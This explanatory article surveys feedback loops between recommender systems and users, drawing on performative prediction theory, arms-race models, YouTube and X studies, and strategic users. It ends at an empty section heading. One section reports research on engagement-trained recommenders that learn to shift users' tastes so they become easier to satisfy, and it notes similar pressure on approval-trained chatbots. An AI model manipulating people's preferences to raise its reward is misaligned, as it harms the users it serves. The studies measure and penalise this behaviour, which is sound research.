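# Feedback loops and arms races between recommender or persuasion systems and the people who respond to them

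## How a system and its users can drive each other, and when the process escalates

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts, songs or products to show a person, usually by predicting what that person will do with them. Search engines rank web pages in much the same way, while chatbots and persuasive language models choose words. Companies tune all of these systems on records of how people reacted, such as what they clicked, how long they watched and which answers they rated highly. But an earlier version of the system had already influenced those reactions. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the behaviour that its owners later use to tune it.

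When a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site puts it at the top of the page, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If the visitor does, the site logs the view as further support for the prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives this as an example of a self-fulfilling prediction and contrasts it with a self-defeating one: a navigation service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. Much of what happens later depends on whether people's responses reinforce the prediction, as the viewers' do, or undermine it, as the drivers' do.

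Viewers and drivers are two kinds of responding agent, which is any person, firm or AI system that changes its behaviour because of what a recommender or persuasion system does. Some users are strategic and click, or avoid clicking, partly to change what the system will show them later. Publishers and video makers also respond, by studying what a ranking favours and making more of it. Rival systems respond to each other when two apps compete for the same users' time and each company retunes its app after the other does. The responding agent can also be a simulated audience, meaning a language model instructed to react as a customer, voter or user would. Developers can tune a persuasive model against it.

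The target metric is the quantity that a company tunes its system to increase. Very often it is some form of engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. The metric may differ from what the designers or the users want, which leaves room for gaming. Gaming is effort that raises the metric without giving users what the metric was meant to measure, and clickbait is a familiar example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) connects gaming with Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper adds that a loop can run without any gaming. The drivers on the crowded road, for example, were not trying to fool the navigation service.

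### Best responses, leaders and followers

In game theory, an agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others are doing. An equilibrium is a set of actions, possibly randomised, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its action alone. In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds. A platform that fixes a ranking rule and then watches creators adjust to it is the leader, whether or not its engineers plan for those adjustments.

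Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, work through the case of a bank that scores loan applicants by their risk of default. An applicant can change some entries on file, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. Each change takes effort or money. The applicant's best response is the version of the file for which the gain from a better score most exceeds the effort and money spent. If the effort and money required rise with the square of the change, the applicant shifts each changeable entry in proportion to the weight that the bank's model puts on it. In this example, the changes have no effect on whether the applicant will repay, so they only game the score.

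A bank acting as a leader would work out these shifts in advance and choose the scoring rule that performs best after them. In practice, organisations tend to wait until the predictions go wrong and then refit the model.

### Retraining and the stable point

Retraining means fitting a model again on data gathered while its previous version was in use. Perdomo and colleagues developed performative prediction, a general theory of retraining for predictions that change what they predict. The theory centres on a distribution map, which gives the distribution of data that would follow from deploying each model an organisation might choose. Ordinary machine learning assumes that this distribution is the same whichever model is deployed. The map does not explain why people respond, and in its basic form it ignores earlier deployments, so the same model always produces the same distribution of data.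 This is a real simplification for a music service, for example, where a listener's taste today depends on years of past playlists.

A stable point is a model that retraining on the data it produces leaves unchanged. The question of whether such a point can exist predates machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true, provided that the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate Simon's argument with a square that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical, both running from 0 to 1. Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where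 forecast and outcome are equal. This shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but not how to reach it by trial and error, which is what retraining amounts to.

The 2020 theorem gives conditions under which trial and error works. It needs three quantities:

- Sensitivity is how far behaviour, and hence the data, shifts for a given change in the deployed model.
- Smoothness, written β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. (The loss is the penalty for prediction error that training tries to make small.)
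- Strong convexity, written γ, is the least sharpness with which the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best fit.

If the sensitivity is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the model's distance from that point by at most the sensitivity times β/γ.

Comparing two versions of a model that differ by one unit shows why. The data they produce differ by at most the sensitivity, and that difference tilts the loss by at most β times as much. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, tilting it shifts its lowest point by at most the tilt divided by γ, so the shift is smaller when the sides are steeper. After retraining, the gap between the two models is therefore at most sensitivity × β/γ. When that number is below one, every round brings the versions closer together, and they converge to a single point. When people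 respond so strongly that it reaches one or more, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases at and beyond this limit in which retraining never settles. They also show that retraining can fail to settle if the loss lacks either smoothness or strong convexity, however weakly people respond.

### Settling, cycling and escalating

For example, suppose a model predicts an average, and each prediction shifts that average so that the next prediction is 10 + e × the last one, starting from 0. The number e measures how strongly people respond. It is positive for the video, where a high prediction raises viewing, and negative for the road, where a forecast of long delays keeps drivers away and shortens the delays. With squared error as the loss, the smoothness and strong convexity constants are equal, so the theorem guarantees convergence whenever e is between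 −1 and 1.

| e | Successive predictions | Stable point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 … | 20 | settles |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 … | about 6.67 | settles after overshooting |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 … | 5 | cycles |
| 1.2 | 0, 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 … | −50 | escalates |

The stable point is the prediction that retraining leaves unchanged, 10/(1 − e), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by e. With e = 0.5 the distance halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5. With e = −1 the distance stays the same size but changes sign, so the predictions keep alternating between 10 and 0, on either side of the stable point at 5. With e = 1.2 the stable point is −50, and each retraining increases the distance from it by a fifth. Real quantities, such as daily viewing hours, have limits, so in practice escalation means growth until something outside the equation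 stops it.

Cycling can also come from a sudden jump in behaviour. In another example from the 2020 paper, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is one half or more and 1 when it is less. There is no stable point, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Such jumps occur wherever somebody acts on a cut-off, such as when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level.

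### Why a stable model can still be a poor one

A model is stable when it is already the best fit to the data gathered after people respond to it. A different model might still do better once people had responded to that one. In the table, the stable model is also the best possible one, because the prediction shifts only the average outcome and not the spread, so no model can do better than getting the average right.

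Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable prediction, one that is correct once announced, may not have the lowest error. For example, a coin might land heads 70% of the time when the announced prediction is 50%, with each percentage point above 50 raising the true chance of heads by a fifth of a point. The stable prediction is then 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. Announcing 83.3% raises the true chance only to 76.7%, so the prediction is wrong, but the expected squared error drops to 0.1833. The error falls because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

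Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. A platform learns by finding out what people like, and steers by moving them towards something easier to predict or more profitable. Plain retraining does not steer deliberately, since each round treats the latest data as given, though it may well move people as a side effect. A platform that anticipates people's response will steer on purpose if that lowers the loss. In game theory, the model that performs best after people respond is the leader's choice in a leader-and-follower game, while a stable point corresponds to an ordinary equilibrium in which each side responds to the other's current action.

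The 2020 paper proves that the distance between any stable point and the best model is at most proportional to the sensitivity, so the two are close when people barely react. When people react strongly, the two can be far apart, and the better model is hard to find. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that anyone can check stability by refitting the model on the data at hand and seeing whether it changes. Checking that a model is the best one, however, requires knowing how people would respond to all the others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because none of the data the system collects there contradicts it. A recommender escapes, if at all, by exploration, which means showing items that it does not predict to be best in order to learn about them.

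### Two sides that both adapt

So far one side learns and the other reacts by a fixed rule. A search engine and the firms that write pages for it both learn, and so do two platforms that copy each other. The classic model of this situation comes from the study of war. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who also worked on the mathematics of weather, described the armaments x and y of two hostile nations with a pair of equations:

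rate of change of x = k·y − a·x + g

rate of change of y = l·x − b·y + h

The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each nation arms in response to the other. The restraint terms a and b represent the cost and fatigue to each nation of maintaining its own forces. The constants g and h represent standing grievances and can be negative when a nation is content.

The process settles when a × b is greater than k × l, and escalates when it is smaller. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, derives this condition from the equations' characteristic roots, but it also follows from tracing an extra unit of arms around the loop. Suppose the first nation holds one more unit. The second nation's level then settles l/b units higher, and the first nation's level rises in response by k/a units for each unit the second added. After one loop,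 the original unit has become (k × l)/(a × b) units, and if this is less than one, the disturbance dies away. This is the same test as in retraining, but with two links in the loop instead of one.

A numerical example gives the same result. With both restraint terms at 1, both grievances at 10 and both reaction terms at 0.5, each side settles at 20. If the reaction terms are 1.2 instead, the resting point is −50 and both sides climb without limit. The two sides start level and stay level as they climb. This is the pattern people usually mean by "arms race", in which each side raises its effort because the other has, often with little change in relative standing.

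Because stability depends on the product of the two reaction terms, a weak reaction on one side can offset a strong one on the other. Reaction terms of 2 and 0.3 multiply to 0.6, and the pair still settles. Adding participants can have the opposite effect. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that every pair among three nations can be stable while the trio is not. Suppose three nations each have a reaction term of 0.6 and a restraint term of 1. Any two alone would settle, since 0.6 times 0.6 is 0.36, which is below 1. But when all three interact, each reacts to two opponents, so its combined reaction of 1.2 exceeds its restraint and arms levels grow without limit. A market with many competing creators or platforms may be closer to the trio than to the pair.

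Escalation also doesn't require hostile intent. If the reaction terms are strong enough, two contented nations can still spiral upwards once their armaments pass a certain level, and Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggression is defensiveness. What each side reacts to matters more than intent. In a variant given in the lecture notes, each nation responds only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, and armaments always settle, however strong the rivalry. Richardson thought this variant could not be the whole story, because arms races do occur. The comparison with retraining is limited because the equations never oscillate when both reaction terms are positive, and a cycle needs at least one side that backs off when the other advances.

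There is little evidence that the model describes real arms races. Richardson tested it on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He treated the two alliances as identical for simplicity and plotted the yearly growth of the total against its level. The points fell very close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, but there were only four of them. Smith adds that spending can also grow exponentially from causes inside each country, without either reacting to the other, and that the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the figures alone. India and Pakistan seemed to follow the equations for a time, on data from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both went nuclear.

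Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, called such a treatment "a caricature", and elsewhere he said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". That description may fit an automatic retraining schedule better than it fits a government cabinet. The equations are still most useful here for comparing how much each side's restraint weakens the loop with how much its reaction strengthens it.

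### What the 2026 papers prove beyond the 2020 theorem

The original theorem covers only weak responses. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that where retraining fails, almost certainly no other procedure can efficiently find a stable model in general. Just past the limit, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as computing an equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a problem for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. The result holds even for squared error and responses that are linear in the model, as in the table above. The stable point in the table can be found with one division, but the hard cases have many parameters, each confined to a range and each affecting the others. These are worst cases, and the proof leaves open whether any actual recommender resembles them.

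Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get round the obstacle by accepting a mixture of models as a solution, with the organisation drawing one model at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture generates. No-regret algorithms are learning methods whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. A mixture that gives equal weight to every model such a method produces during its run is stable to within the method's average regret, however people respond, even if their responses jump suddenly.

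Common procedures that qualify include gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, and retraining on all the data so far instead of only the latest batch. In the cycling row of the table, a first prediction of 0 leads to an outcome of 10, and a second prediction of 10 leads to an outcome of 0. A model retrained on both outcomes predicts their average, 5, which leads to an outcome of 5 and ends the cycle.

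The same argument covers several learners that shape each other's data, and people whose reactions depend on every model they have encountered before. This improves considerably on earlier theorems about several learners, which required their combined influence to be small. That condition gets harder to meet with each additional learner.

The method may still require a great many deployments, which is a practical problem because a large social network gathers data by the hour but might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore counts deployments. Its procedure needs roughly d × log(1/ε) of them, where d is the number of parameters and ε the permitted error, and Farina and Perdomo prove that at high precision no method can do much better in the worst case. This greatly reduces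 the number of deployments for a small model, but a recommender with millions of parameters would still need far more than a few dozen. They also show that when the response is weak enough for the 2020 theorem, or exactly at its limit, averaging the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. They do not think this condition often holds, and call the assumption of weak, gradual influence "patently false in practice".

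A loop that has escalated as far as it can go still counts as stable in this broad sense. The theorems assume that losses are bounded. If predictions in the escalating row of the table are capped at 100, ordinary retraining reaches the cap on its seventh refit and stays there, with a true average of 130. The model counts as stable because no permitted model fits better. A stable model can also have a high loss. According to the paper on online algorithms, in some worst cases the stable solutions have the highest loss of all, measured after people have responded. The paper leaves open when a stable solution is also the best one.

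Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more hopeful about strong responses. He assumes that the outcome has two parts, one proportional to the model's prediction and one independent of the model. In his example, the outcome is watch time and the independent part is the video's quality. Retraining then follows the table's rule for each video, with quality in place of the 10. To prevent escalation, Hardt penalizes large predictions, which divides each new prediction by a fixed number. In the row with e = 1.2, dividing by 2 stops the escalation, and the sequence becomes 0, 5, 8, 9.8, 10.88 and settles at 12.5.

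That figure differs from both the stable point of the original problem and the quality. But if every video responds equally to promotion, all the predictions are distorted in the same way, so the ranking of the videos is still correct. Hardt says that even if clicks depend 90% on display position and 10% on item quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

The ranking can go wrong when items do not all respond equally, which Hardt's formulas allow. Take two videos of the same quality, 10, one with e = 1.2 and the other with e = 0.5. Under the same penalty, the first settles at 12.5 and the second at about 6.7, so the video whose audience is easier to influence comes out well ahead. The theorem is also useful only if the independent part is worth finding. In Hardt's model, that part may drift over time, but by definition it does not respond to the ranking. Creators break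 this assumption when they make worse videos because those hold attention longer.

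## A recommender and a user whose tastes move with what is shown

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a theoretical study from DeepMind, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) modeled a user whose taste builds up from one recommendation to the next and studied when it would become extreme. The basic theory of retraining does not include this buildup.

The study distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, terms that people often use interchangeably. An echo chamber is a change in the user, in which repeated exposure to an item reinforces their interest in it, upwards or downwards. A filter bubble is the limited selection that a recommender shows. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who plays the same album every day from their own shelf may be in an echo chamber with no recommender involved.

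### How interest runs to an extreme

In the model, a user has an interest score for every item, which may be a single video or a whole category. The score is positive for items the user likes and negative for items they dislike, with no upper or lower limit. At each step the system shows a few items and the user clicks on some of them. The system then updates its estimates, as in any recommender, but the user's scores change too.

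Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. The degeneracy is weak if interest passes any given limit but may come back in between, and strong if it eventually passes each limit and stays beyond it.

To study the echo chamber alone, they suppose that the system shows the same item forever. Their first theorem assumes that each showing has some chance of raising interest when interest is above a certain level, and some chance of lowering it when interest is below that level. With a technical condition on continuity, weak degeneracy is then certain, because a run of moves in one direction long enough to take interest out of any bounded range has a fixed chance of happening, and with unlimited showings it eventually does. The second theorem also assumes that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size and that, when interest is far from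 zero, it is expected to move further away by at least a fixed amount. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity.

The simulation has 100 items, and the system shows the user five at each step. The user's interest in each item starts at a random value between −1 and 1. The chance of a click is 50% when interest is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5. Each item also has its own step size d, drawn at random from between −0.01 and 0.01. A click adds d to the user's interest in the item, and showing the item without a click subtracts d.

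The expected change from one showing is therefore d × (2 × click probability − 1). With d = 0.01 and an interest of 1, this is 0.01 × (2 × 0.731 − 1), or about 0.0046 upwards. At an interest of −1 it is 0.0046 downwards, so a mild dislike also tends to grow stronger. If interest followed this expected drift exactly, it would take about 490 showings to climb from 1 to 5. Interest can keep rising after that, but the user already clicks 99% of the time, so further increases barely change how often they click.

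Jiang and colleagues ran five selection rules for 5,000 steps each and averaged the results over 30 runs. They measured how fast the user's interests moved by dividing the distance between current and original interests by the number of steps.

| Rule | Which five items it shows | Speed of degeneration |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | those with the largest d | fastest |
| Oracle | those the user truly likes most at that moment | second |
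| Thompson sampling | those that come top when it draws a plausible click rate for each item at random | third |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | those it has never shown, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for rarely shown items | fourth |
| Random | any five | slowest |

No real company could run either oracle, because both require facts about the user that nobody can observe. Under every rule except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most.

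### Items that pull interest back to zero

In this simulation, d is negative for about half of the items, so Jiang and colleagues cannot be right that their second theorem makes interest diverge for every item. When d is negative, a click lowers interest and a showing without a click raises it, as with a song that the listener tires of and later misses. The theorem does not apply to these items because interest always drifts back towards zero on average. With d = −0.01, for example, the expected change is −0.0046 at an interest of 1 and +0.0046 at an interest of −1.

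The first theorem still applies, because every showing has some chance of moving interest either way. But interest can take an extremely long time to move far from zero. With d = −0.01, it typically stays within about 0.1 of zero and spends less than a billionth of a billionth as much time at 1 as at zero, so for practical purposes it has settled. The paper's appendix also includes cases that settle. In its linear version, each showing multiplies interest by 1 + k and adds a constant, and interest settles if 1 + k lies between −1 and 1, the same condition that applied to e in the earlier table of predictions.

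The mistake does not affect the ranking of the five rules, which comes from the simulation and not the theorem, but it does affect how far the result generalises. A recommender can drive taste to an extreme only through items that people want more of after seeing them, and we cannot learn from the model how common such items are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that interest is hidden and that anyone studying the problem in practice would need a good proxy for it.

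### Accuracy, exploration and new items

An accurate system speeds the process up because it shows people what they already like best. They click, their interest rises, and the same items become even more likely to stay at the top of the list. An item shown at all 5,000 steps can move interest by up to 50 points. Under the random rule, each item appears only about 250 times, so it can move interest by at most about 2.5 points.

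A little randomness in the Oracle's ranking can speed up degeneration. Without it, the Oracle tends to lock onto whatever the user liked at the start, including items with a small d. A small disturbance gives other items a chance, and those with a larger d then climb past the original favourites. In runs of 20,000 steps, the Oracle degenerated faster with some noise than with none, and degeneration slowed only as the noise grew. This complicates the case for exploration as a way out of a stable but poor model, because exploration may lead the system to whatever the person is most easily drawn into.

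Since repetition drives the process, a supply of new items can stop it. If a system shows five items per step and the pool grows by five per step, it never needs to repeat an item. With slower growth, the average number of showings per item keeps rising. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, starting from 100 items. When the pool grew with the square root of time, to 600 items, interest stopped drifting under the random rule and almost stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time, to about 50,000 items. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate because they kept showing the same top-ranked items.

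New items therefore help only if the system shows them and they are new in the way that matters to the user. If the user is interested in a topic rather than a particular video, any number of new videos on that topic count as one old item.

Selection can also narrow when taste does not change. Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, fitted a recommender to 94,157 film ratings from 1,000 users of MovieLens, a film-rating site. In each round, the system recommended 100 films to each simulated user, recorded its own predicted ratings as if the user had watched and rated every film, and then retrained. Diversity, measured as the average distance between a user's films across 1,128 descriptive tags, fell by about 7% in ten rounds, from 6.75 to 6.30. This is a filter bubble by the DeepMind definition, although the paper's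 title calls it an echo chamber. The simulated users never refuse a recommendation or disagree with a predicted rating, though doing so is the most obvious way the loop might break.

### What audits of YouTube can separate

Researchers often study real recommenders by building automated accounts that watch videos and record what the site suggests next. *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) used such accounts to watch a series of videos promoting misinformation, up to 30 minutes of each, and then do the same with videos debunking it. In some cases a filter bubble was detectable after 20 videos. Because an automated account has no tastes to change, this kind of audit can measure a filter bubble but not an echo chamber.

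Automated accounts also help separate the recommender's effect from the user's own choices. In an audit published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, the accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people and then followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. According to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*, the accounts then watched less partisan material, on average, than the people they had copied. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes one of the researchers, Manoel Ribeiro, as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than they normally do. The audit also found that when an account switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video became moderate after about 30 videos, while the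 homepage took longer.

This is good evidence that users' own preferences had more influence than the recommender at the time. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop as a whole, because earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences, and an account that copies a person's history also copies any effects the system had already had on it.

Other work also suggests that users' choices play a part. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people reached political videos through links on other sites, or already subscribed to the extreme channels they watched. But it also covers an audit of 100,000 automated accounts, from which researchers argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to extreme content, and another audit that found content became slightly more extreme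 as accounts followed more recommendations. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even slight amplification can do harm across so many users and over time.

### Experiments on viewers

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how the recommendations affect people. They built a copy of the YouTube interface, filled it with videos and recommendation links from the real site, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. The videos were about gun control and the minimum wage.

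In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. They started with an assigned video and after each one chose the next from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the suggestions took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for others the suggestions were evenly split. After up to five videos, participants answered questions again. *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, from Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, reports an average viewing time of 23 minutes. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations become steadily more extreme, by assigning people to video sequences that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

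The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their political attitudes. The first video did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the surveys could detect some change. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of susceptible people, and that an earlier version of YouTube may have behaved differently.

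A feedback loop takes many rounds to build up, and five videos allow very few. In the DeepMind model, five showings with d = 0.01 would move an interest of 1 to about 1.02 and raise the chance of a click from 73.1% to 73.6%. No survey would detect a change that small, yet about 490 showings would raise the same user's chance of a click to 99%. The value of d is invented, so this calculation is not evidence that a slow drift exists, but it shows that the experiment could not have detected one. The experiment also measured opinions about policy, whereas the model concerns what people want to watch. Someone could come to strongly want to watch videos about guns without changing their mind about gun control.

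A longer experiment, on the social network X, found effects on opinion. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and reported compliance was above 85%, according to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*.

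The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The algorithm raised the share of right-leaning content by 2.9 points. Moving from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

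Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts that people follow. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off, so their chronological feed included posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced them to. In this feedback loop, a person's own choices preserve the effect of past recommendations. This persistence may also explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

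The effects of switching the algorithm on come from the 24% of users, roughly 1,200 people, who started on the chronological feed. The experiment did not assign starting feeds at random, so these users may differ from the majority who started on the algorithmic feed, and part of the asymmetry could reflect that difference. The average shift was also towards one side of politics, whereas under the DeepMind model we would expect left-wing and right-wing users to move apart, each towards what they already liked. The study found no sign of growing hostility between them. X's feed seems to have persuaded people more than it reinforced their existing tastes.

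The News Minute also describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers re-ranked X feeds to show fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. Users' feelings about their political opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers compared to about three years of ordinary change. Together with the seven-week study, this makes it hard to argue that feeds have no effect on attitudes. Neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether the effects keep growing, level off or fade. *T-RECS* (2021), which introduced a tool for simulating recommenders, noted that feedback effects may emerge only over time, so studies that look at a single moment may miss them.

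### Recommenders that gain by changing tastes

So far the recommender has changed tastes as a side effect of predicting clicks. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider a recommender that benefits from changing them. If a company trains a system to maximise engagement over months, the system can raise its score by moving users towards tastes that are easy to satisfy. It needs no instruction to do this, because reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error towards whatever behaviour raises its long-run total. Training a chatbot on its users' approval can create similar pressure.

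Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. The users all start near 130 degrees, and their tastes drift towards whatever they expect the system to offer. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees are more predictable, and so easier to keep engaged. A system trained on long-run engagement moved users' tastes away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. A system trained only on immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

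To judge such shifts, a designer needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues used two that they called "safe": the tastes users had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They estimated how engaging the chosen items would have been to a user with each set of tastes. If the items would hardly have engaged such a user, the system is succeeding only because it has changed the user's tastes. For penalised training, they added both scores to ordinary engagement with equal weight.

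| System | Engagement with users' current tastes | With their original tastes | With tastes formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system earns the most engagement, but its users would have found its choices worthless by their original tastes. The penalty corrects this but lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is a 30% drop and leaves engagement below what the simple short-term system achieves. A company that depends on engagement would be reluctant to accept that loss.

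Real companies cannot observe tastes directly, so the paper also tests a version that uses only users' past choices to learn how they change. The learned model ranked the systems in the right order, and penalised training against it worked nearly as well as training against the true simulated users. But it overrated the worst system, which was trained against the learned model without a penalty. That system's true total across the three measures was 3.36, while the learned model's estimate was 7.17. A designer could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but its estimate of how much harm either would do may be unreliable.

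The reference points have deeper problems. Random recommendations are not neutral. If two-thirds of a catalogue is crime drama, random selection will give people a taste for it, and in the DeepMind simulation even random recommendations pushed interests towards extremes. Original tastes are not an ideal either, because a system that protected them perfectly would never introduce anyone to a new genre such as jazz. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these problems and treat the measures as a cautious way to flag shifts that deserve a closer look. They also concede that they designed their simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, which may not be the case in real settings.

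Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends to systems in use. Carroll and colleagues described rapidly growing interest in reinforcement learning for recommenders, with notable work at YouTube and Meta and significant gains in real-world performance. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, say that these methods are still largely experimental and that few production systems use them. If they are right, the smaller, unplanned shift that comes from short-term prediction is the more pressing concern for now.

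### When creators' opinions move too

All of these models either fix the supply of content or let it grow regardless of the audience. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) let creators' opinions change as well. Each user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current one, their friends' opinions and the content they have just seen. Each creator's is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current one and the opinions of the audience the recommender has sent them.

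Suppose a user's opinion starts at 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a creator's starts at 0. Each repeatedly updates to a weighted average of their original opinion (weight 0.2), their own current opinion (0.4) and the other's current opinion (0.4). If the creator never moved, the user would settle at 0.2. When both move, the user settles at 0.36 and the creator at 0.24. The creator's move toward the user leaves the user closer to their original opinion.

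Nothing escalates here, because a weighted average always stays within the range of the opinions it combines. With many users and creators, the problem is clustering. A recommender that always matches people with the closest content gives each creator a like-minded audience, and the creator moves towards that audience. Schüepp and colleagues show that the creators end up in clusters. Users also cluster more when recommended content influences them more.

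The proposed alternative considers the opinions of people up to a chosen number of links away in the user's social network. Including more distant connections reduces the clustering but also lowers satisfaction. The size of that trade-off depends on a strong assumption, that satisfaction is the closeness between the content and the user's existing opinion. The model therefore counts users as less satisfied when they see opposing views, even if they enjoy engaging with them.

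Because they look at longer periods, De Pasquale and colleagues are more optimistic about the tradeoffs of correcting an imbalance. They argue that a one-time correction may not last, because the loops that produced the imbalance keep running and can bring it back. A continuing correction might offset its drawbacks by keeping a wider range of users and creators on the platform.

The field experiments can also miss changes in what creators make. The studies of YouTube and X compared groups of people who drew on the same stock of videos or posts. If years of ranking had already changed that stock, both groups would have seen the change, and it would not have appeared as a difference between them. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on beliefs misses this second effect, in which posters learn from ranking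 what spreads and gradually change the information available to everyone.

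## Users who act to change what they are shown

Strategic users try to influence their later recommendations, unlike the users in the previous section, whose tastes changed without their intending it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, contrast strategic users with naive users, who react only to the item in front of them. A strategic user and a naive user with identical tastes can therefore behave differently. Creators who adapt to a ranking are also strategic, but they want a larger audience rather than a better feed.

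### Skipping a video you would enjoy

Cen and colleagues give the example of a user who comes across a cat video. She would enjoy it, but she likes most other videos more, and she believes that watching it will make the site show her nothing but cat videos. Their example has no numbers, so suppose that she will see ten videos in all, and that a cat video is worth 2 points to her, any other video 3, and skipping 0.

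If she watches, she gets ten cat videos worth 2 points each, for a total of 20. If she skips, she gets nothing now and 3 points from each of the next nine videos, for a total of 27. A naive user watches because 2 points now is more than 0, while a strategic user skips. With only three videos in the session, both choices would give her 6 points, so skipping is better only if she expects to see more than three.

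Her choice also depends on how she thinks the site works. If she believes it tracks likes but not watch time, she can watch the cat video without liking it and expect 29 points. If she is wrong, she will get the cat videos and only 20 points. In the formal model, a strategic user maximises the total expected payoff over the session, given a belief about the algorithm that may be false.

This suggests two ways to detect strategic users. Unlike naive users, they should change their behaviour when they learn something new about the algorithm, and when their actions start to affect what they will see later.

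### The music-player experiment

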